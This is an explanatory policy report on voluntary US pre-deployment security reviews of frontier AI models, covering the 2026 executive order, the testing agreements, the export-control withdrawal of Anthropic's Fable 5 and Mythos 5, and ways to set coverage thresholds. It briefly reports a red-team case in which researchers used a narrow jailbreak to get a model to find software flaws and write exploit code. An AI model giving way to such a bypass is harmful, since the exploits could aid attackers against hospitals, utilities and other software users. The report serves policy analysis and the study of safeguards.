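# Negotiating voluntary pre-deployment security standards for frontier AI models

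## What are governments and developers negotiating?

A pre-deployment security standard sets terms for how the developer of a powerful AI model guards it and lets a government examine it before public release. No US federal law requires developers to accept such terms, and successive administrations have sought them by agreement, most recently through a framework that the Trump administration completed in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409. The order is public, but the framework has not been published, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously.

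### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. To make one, a developer runs a vast amount of text and code through a neural network and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Anyone with a copy of the final weights can run the model without the developer and train it to stop refusing. Most customers instead send requests over the internet to a copy on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, check accounts or cut a customer off. These measures and the model's refusals are usually called safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, permanently gives up most of this control.

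Developers usually release a model in stages. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, often to write code or help with research. A small approved group outside the company then gets access in a limited preview, and general release follows. Developers already test models during this process. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) lists internal safety evaluations, early-access programmes and outside "red-team" testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. A government that wants early access has to get it at some point in this sequence. If it gets access very early, the model may still change during the assessment. If it waits until after the preview, other organisations will already have the model.

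Governments wanted that look mainly because of one skill, the ability to find and exploit errors in software. Large programs contain errors, and a person who finds one can report it so that the maker issues a repair (a patch), or can write an exploit, code that uses the error to break in. Finding errors and writing exploits is slow work even for skilled people. A model that does both by itself, across many programs, helps defenders and attackers alike, so it matters a good deal who has it first. Software makers with a few weeks' start can repair flaws before intruders look for them with the same tool, provided that the hospitals and utilities running the software install the patches.

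Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026 when it gave its new model Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) attributes the restricted rollout to concern about the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities on its own. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), treats Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the executive order. The dates make this plausible, but it is the commentators' inference, as the order names no model and refers only to "new national security considerations".

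### How the talks got here

Voluntary testing agreements predate the order. In July 2023, under President Biden, seven developers agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included testing their systems for security before release, both internally and with outsiders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, an accompanying White House document limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (CNAS, 2023). Read literally, that excludes a model that only equals the best one on the market.

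The agreements of August 2024 were more specific about access. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, signed one memorandum with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Under each, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

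President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name accompanied a change in focus. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, to AI security, such as protecting a system from cyberattack.

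On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, so five leading developers now had testing arrangements with it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but does not name the models or give results. Developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators cannot learn what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards when it refuses to write an exploit. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

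The government was already testing models before release when the White House prepared its order. Trump had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much had changed. SiliconANGLE called the signed version narrower, while an editor's note to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described it as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The two descriptions may be compatible. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the main change was a cut in the voluntary review window from 90 days to 30, which alters little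 of the text but matters a great deal to a company with a launch date.

The order gave the agencies 60 days, which ran out on 1 August. The press was reporting on talks by 1 July. At some point the administration shared a draft and companies sent back edits, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* seems to conflict with this account, citing people familiar with the plans who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Perhaps they had seen the draft and were waiting for the finished text. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had completed the framework on schedule. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers train on, also sent staff to the August meetings, sources told Axios in *White House plans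 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and the White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September.

In late September Trump and leading AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary accord about the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. Unlike negotiations over the framework, it does not settle when the government sees a new model. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor. Both the accord and the framework may soon change, because the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the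 technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That puts its deadline at the start of February 2027.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the release of models. In it, the President gave two tasks to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The departments had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

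Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at advanced cyber work, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. Because that phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, it could give the NSA director the power to set the threshold as well as to decide which models have crossed it. Mondaq's commentary interprets it only as final authority over which models qualify.

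Only cyber ability counts under this definition. A model that gave serious help with a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, regardless of how other agencies assessed it.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Finally, they could work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure.

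The 30 days in the second item count back from release to trusted partners, which normally comes before general release. Much of the press coverage did not clearly distinguish the two releases. The 30 days are also a maximum. Tech Times observed that the order does not require a company to wait the full period, or to hold a model back because federal evaluators have not finished. The order also sets no passing standard and does not require companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

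Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not affect any powers agencies hold under other laws. Another provision states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that objects to how officials have treated its model therefore cannot sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a separate contract.

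Earlier parts of the order explain what the government hoped to do with early access. Section 2 instructs CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure to obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A small water company would benefit little from a model that finds thousands of flaws unless someone sorted them and distributed the patches.

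### The bodies involved

The NSA gathers foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds flaws. This is one reason a developer would care about the word "use" in the order's list of protections. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, suggests that the agency wants broad access. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

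CAISI holds the signed agreements, has done the evaluations and remains the industry's main point of contact in government, but its role under the order is unclear. The order never names it. Its parent, NIST, is consulted on the design of the tests and the framework, but is not among those the NSA director must consult on a designation. CAISI has since been renamed to match the administration's new term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations, which cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. The other agencies are responsible for the classified benchmark. The two sides do work together. On 20 October, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance with the renamed centre and CISA on handling incidents that arise while organisations test AI systems. It is less clear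 how they divide the review of a particular model. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August said that various officials would take part in a review, with no single office in charge.

Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work closely with UK AISI on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST lists a pre-deployment test the two institutes ran jointly. The 2026 order gives UK AISI no role.

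### Four terms and one model

An agreement has to settle which models it covers, how much time the government gets, how secure the model must be in the meantime, and who may use it first. Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in January. The developer's engineers start using it on 1 February, twenty outside organisations get a preview on 1 April, and the public gets access on 1 May.

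The other terms apply only if the model is covered. If Heron scores below the threshold, or if the developer never asks for a determination and declines to cooperate, the launch plan doesn't change. The form of release may matter as much as the score. Axios' sources said in August that the framework covers only closed models. If so, a developer that planned to publish Heron's weights on 1 May would fall outside it, even though the model's hacking ability would be the same.

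If Heron is covered, the parties next have to settle whether the thirty days are counted back from the preview or from general release. Counting from the preview gives the government access from 2 March, a month before anyone else outside the company. If the evaluators need longer than a month, the developer has to either move the preview or go ahead without their findings. Counting from general release gives the government access on 1 April, the same morning as the twenty partners, who will already be using the model when the evaluators discover any problems.

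Security matters during the weeks when only the company has Heron, a period the launch plan hardly mentions. A thief who copies the weights in February would have the model before the government does, and no later decision about partners or dates could get it back. Strict protection could also slow the developer's work with the model. Axios' sources described high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses a model, and limits on "employees" during the review, but did not make clear whose employees they meant. If they meant the developer's, engineers who had worked with Heron every day since February would lose some or all of their access on 2 March.

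Governments and developers may also disagree about which twenty organizations get the preview. The developer might choose its largest customers and a few security firms, while officials might prefer power companies and small banks, which have more to lose from an attack and fewer staff able to run the model. Suppose one of the twenty is a British bank that runs the same software as its American competitors. If the agreement limits the preview to American organizations, the American banks can start looking for flaws on 1 April, but the British bank has to wait until 1 May, when attackers get Heron too.

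## How voluntary is a voluntary framework?

Under the order, Heron's developer may reject all of these terms and launch on 1 May as planned. Its choice would depend on what it gains by cooperating and what officials could do to it after a refusal. What officials could do was mostly guesswork until 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order. That day, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide.

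### What each side wants

Developers want reviews to end on a known date, because they can't schedule a launch around a review that officials may extend or repeat. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only as a limited preview, because the government had asked it to. The company said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the talks that followed covered benchmarks, timelines and access to new models inside the US and abroad.

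Companies also care about secrecy. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security, but also to face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It adds that federal systems holding these details could become a target for attackers.

The Information reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying in Washington, despite their leaders' mutual dislike, for government reviews to also cover competitors that trail them, such as Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Some of those competitors preferred that officials concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous. Self-interest explains both positions well enough, because a 30-day wait that applied only to OpenAI and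 Anthropic would give their competitors time to catch up.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) offers a more cynical account, in which the largest firms may like a process that runs on official discretion. If they trust their own influence, they can help decide who counts as a trusted partner and keep smaller competitors out. The theory fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which was also a leading firm when Commerce acted against it. But the smaller companies do seem worried. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the large developers at the White House meeting in August agreed to the framework.

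OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how much power the government should have. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not stop a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails testing (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

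Officials want to know what a model can do before outsiders have it, and to give software makers time to issue patches. They also want to keep the model away from adversaries' armies and intelligence services, which is harder to reconcile with selling it worldwide. But officials also have reasons not to press too hard. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that strict controls cut off the revenue American firms need to develop their next products and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. In August a group of senators warned that buyers may adopt Chinese models as a hedge if they think a secretive "black-box" process can suddenly cut off American ones (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

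If the talks fail, the developer can release its model anyway, as the order provides no penalty. The government then has to use powers outside the order. It is a large customer and can stop buying. It could try the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, though Trump had not invoked it as of July 2026 (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). It can also use export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons without a licence.

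### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. (Some accounts, including the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), date Mythos 5 to April, apparently confusing it with the earlier Mythos model.)

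The US government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

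Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. What happened next is in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a claim by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Neither Anthropic's statement of 12 June nor its later timeline mentions such a request.

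At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or give access to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, from a copy of the letter, that his stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern. Both accounts could be true, because Lutnick could have named the risk without giving evidence for it.

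Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Customers abroad got no warning or transition period. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the action hurt people who were using the models to defend networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

Anthropic complied but objected to the reasoning. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In later tests, every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. However, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders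 would ask. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to define that power in a statute with a transparent and fair process.

The government's fullest public defence came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacement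 and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have changed its mind, or it may have judged the safeguards strong but not strong enough for this model. Neither side has published the evaluation.

Pressure to explain the decision grew during the outage. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. They asked for the evidence, whether other models had the same ability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could resume. They wanted an answer by 26 June, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office.

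On that day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off, so the less guarded model came back first. That makes sense if the government cared more about who was using the models than about how readily the models refused requests. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that in the same letter Lutnick noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

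The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the government expanded early access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement withdrawing the 12 June controls for both models, so S&P Global seems wrong to call the reversal partial. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and users were without Fable 5 for 19, which is why both figures are reported.

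### What would a developer lose by refusing?

A hypothetical example shows how such a threat could affect a developer's choice. Suppose that each day of delay before launch costs the developer *k*, so that a full 30-day review costs 30*k*. If it refuses the review it launches on time, but runs a 50 per cent risk that the government will force it to withdraw the model for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was offline. Call the cost of each withdrawn day *w*. The expected cost of refusing is

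0.5 × 19 × *w* = 9.5*w*.

Submitting is cheaper when a day of withdrawal costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a day of delay (30*k* < 9.5*w*).

A day of withdrawal might well cost a developer more than a day of delay. A delayed launch mostly postpones sales, while a withdrawal takes a working product away from customers who have built their own services on it, and some of them will not come back. But a day of withdrawal would have to cost much more for the review to save money. If the daily costs were equal, a 30-day review would cost more than a 19-day withdrawal, even if the withdrawal were certain.

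The result changes a good deal if the review overlaps with testing that the developer would have done anyway. If 20 of the 30 days run alongside the company's own safety evaluations, the review adds only ten days, and submitting is worthwhile once a withdrawn day costs about 1.05*k*. Threats alone could not lower the figure this far, because with no overlap it would be about 1.6*k* even if withdrawal were certain. If the whole review fits inside the developer's existing schedule, it adds no delay, and any risk of withdrawal is a reason to submit. Officials who want companies to take part may therefore gain more by starting reviews early than by making withdrawal seem more likely.

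The example so far assumes that developers who submit a model are safe from having it withdrawn, but the history of Fable 5 suggests otherwise. Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards, and the model was still withdrawn three days after launch. Developers have less reason to cooperate if the government might act against them anyway. Suppose submitting only halves the risk of withdrawal, from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected saving falls to 4.75*w*, and a withdrawn day must cost more than 6.3*k* before a full 30-day delay is worth accepting.

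These figures leave out revenue from government contracts, goodwill, and any wish to avoid helping criminals, all of which would favour submitting. They also leave out the risk that a trade secret leaks during the review, which would count against submitting.

### A licence in all but name?

Several critics have concluded that the framework is voluntary only on paper. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It accepts that no single step by the administration created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. Its argument depends on four premises.

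Events in June showed that the government can, in practice, take a frontier model off the market. However, Commerce had formally restricted only foreign persons, and no court has tested its authority.

Developers believe that it would do so again. The best evidence is the testimony of Kessler, the official who runs export controls. A congressman doubted whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the order's process, and that companies now knew this. His reply is hard to read as anything but a link between the voluntary process and a compulsory one.

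Because they believe this, developers change their plans when officials ask. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.6 was starting as a limited preview at the government's request and that the company had planned an open launch. The request and the change are on record, but the motive is an inference. OpenAI may have feared the treatment Anthropic got, shared the government's worry, or wanted goodwill from a large customer.

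The last premise is that officials now make the decisions a licensing authority makes, namely what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. According to Axios, the White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. There is good evidence that officials influenced GPT-5.6's release date and who got early access. There is much less evidence about standards, since the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

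If all four hold, a developer needs permission in practice even though no rule requires it. The argument would be stronger with an example of a developer punished for declining the framework. The Fable 5 case isn't one, because the framework did not exist in June and Anthropic had cooperated with testing. The Brennan Center, writing four days after the Commerce letter, was more cautious. It thought developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections after the 30 days, but knew they might face legal and financial retaliation.

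The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which defenders of the administration can cite, doesn't limit agencies' other legal powers, so Commerce could send its letter ten days later without contradicting the text. A developer can use the disclaimer to show that the order doesn't require it to wait, but not to stop an export control.

They can also say that the withdrawal was ordinary export enforcement. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this use unprecedented. Export enforcement is also an awkward defence against a charge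 of licensing, since the letter imposed a licence requirement. Once Anthropic found that it could not separate foreigners from Americans, the requirement governed domestic use as well.

A better reply is that any government needs some way to stop a dangerous release quickly. The Center for American Progress largely agrees. It says that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president who can use the power in secret and without published criteria, and who might favour a company in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress. R Street, which favours free markets, is more sceptical. It argues that every model has flaws that need patching, and that a government that may shut one down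 whenever somebody reports a flaw will be tempted to do so. Lawmakers in both chambers introduced bills in July that would require testing before deployment and a way to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### What the law allows

The administration had a legal reason to keep the framework voluntary. A president needs a statute to impose a compulsory permit system, and the order invokes none. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that the courts would quickly have blocked such a system. Any force the framework has must come from elsewhere, so the reach of export law matters a great deal.

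Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. As Mayer Brown observes, public knowledge of the models' abilities gives the fear of diversion some factual basis, but nobody had used these grounds before to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

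Someone who uses a model over the internet may not have received an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer who handles the weights has plainly received something of this kind, but an ordinary user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model. The Commerce bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

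Commerce could answer that enough access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay finds little support for that argument in the treatment of ordinary software. The regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

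Rozenshtein suggested another route, treating the model's output as the controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might be "information necessary" to use equipment or software that is already controlled. This avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the output. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any outputs, or any controlled items they would help to make. On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The later analyses, written with access to the text, express more doubt about that authority.

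Procedure is another weak point. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. That may be correct for letters issued under the regulation, but Lutnick had also relied on the Act, and Kessler's reply does not obviously answer the members' question about it.

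Free speech protections could also limit the government, though lawyers have explored this less. The export regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, both exemptions stem from First Amendment values of free access to information, and the first gives Anthropic a plausible defence. That defence would presumably help a developer less before launch, when the public does not yet have the model. A condition on a model's output would raise a more direct constitutional problem. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly demand such a condition in exchange for permission to release a model, but offers no evidence that they have done so.

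No court has resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own law firm. A control that lasts 18 days can end before a judge considers it, so a developer with a product to sell can take only limited comfort from a good legal argument.

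Anthropic did fight a separate action in court. In February and March, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim", and WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the judge called the measures "illegal and baseless". The case does not concern export law, but it shows that a court will question a national security claim when the evidence for it is thin.

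### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union also asks frontier developers to sign a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the duties it covers are compulsory. The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and imposes heavier duties if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Until formal technical standards exist, Articles 53 and 55 allow a developer to rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets those duties. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means. Signing gives a company an agreed way to make its case to the regulator, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

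A developer deciding whether to sign in Brussels can therefore read the law that will apply to it either way. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the Act's public criteria for classifying risk with the classified American benchmark. A developer can't look up the American threshold, and the order gives it no enforceable right in return for taking part. Nothing in the order would stop Commerce from sending an "is informed" letter the day after a 30-day review is completed. Agencies could promise not to do so without good cause, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June kept that option open. A promise with the force of the European arrangement would have to come from Congress, which would first have to decide what developers owe the public.

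## Which models should be covered?

A developer can't assess a 30-day review until it knows whether the review applies to its model. The order gives no figure for the threshold. On 13 October, two months after officials finished the framework, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things outsiders did not know. Existing laws and proposals define coverage by the amount of computation used in training, what a model can do when tested, how it compares with the best models of the day, or the size of the developer. These methods can produce quite different lists of models.

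### Training compute

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). For some years, new models were better than old ones mainly because their training used more FLOP, so lawmakers adopted the total as a stand-in for ability.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold as California, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump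 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The reporting rule in President Biden's executive order also used 10²⁶.

Of the four tests, compute gives the earliest warning. A developer has to book chips months before a training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take. California's law relies on this and applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a model above the law's compute threshold. But regulators mostly learn the figure from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises both the European and the American rules for depending on self-reported numbers.

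A fixed computation threshold also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable model would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years from now. If the yearly factor is six, it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴. At either rate, the later model would fall outside all three state laws despite being equally capable. The computation needed would

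fall below the European threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

As training budgets grow, more models cross the compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and two exceeded 10²⁶. By the end of 2028 they expect 165 models above 10²⁵ (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). They projected the total computation available for AI, growing about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. Their data leave out obscure models, so the true numbers may be higher, but also include models released only in China, which neither the EU nor the US could regulate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model reaches 10²⁶,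 which seems to be a mistake, since two had done so before California passed its law.

Over time, a fixed training-compute threshold covers models that nobody would call frontier, while missing capable ones that needed little training. The second problem was already visible in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such models generally do better the longer they run on a question, and that computation doesn't count as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if the model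 can make repeated attempts. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning someone else's smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or expanding an existing model.

Even honest developers may count training computation differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or count part of a run twice when the run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious final total. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in California and exempt in New York.

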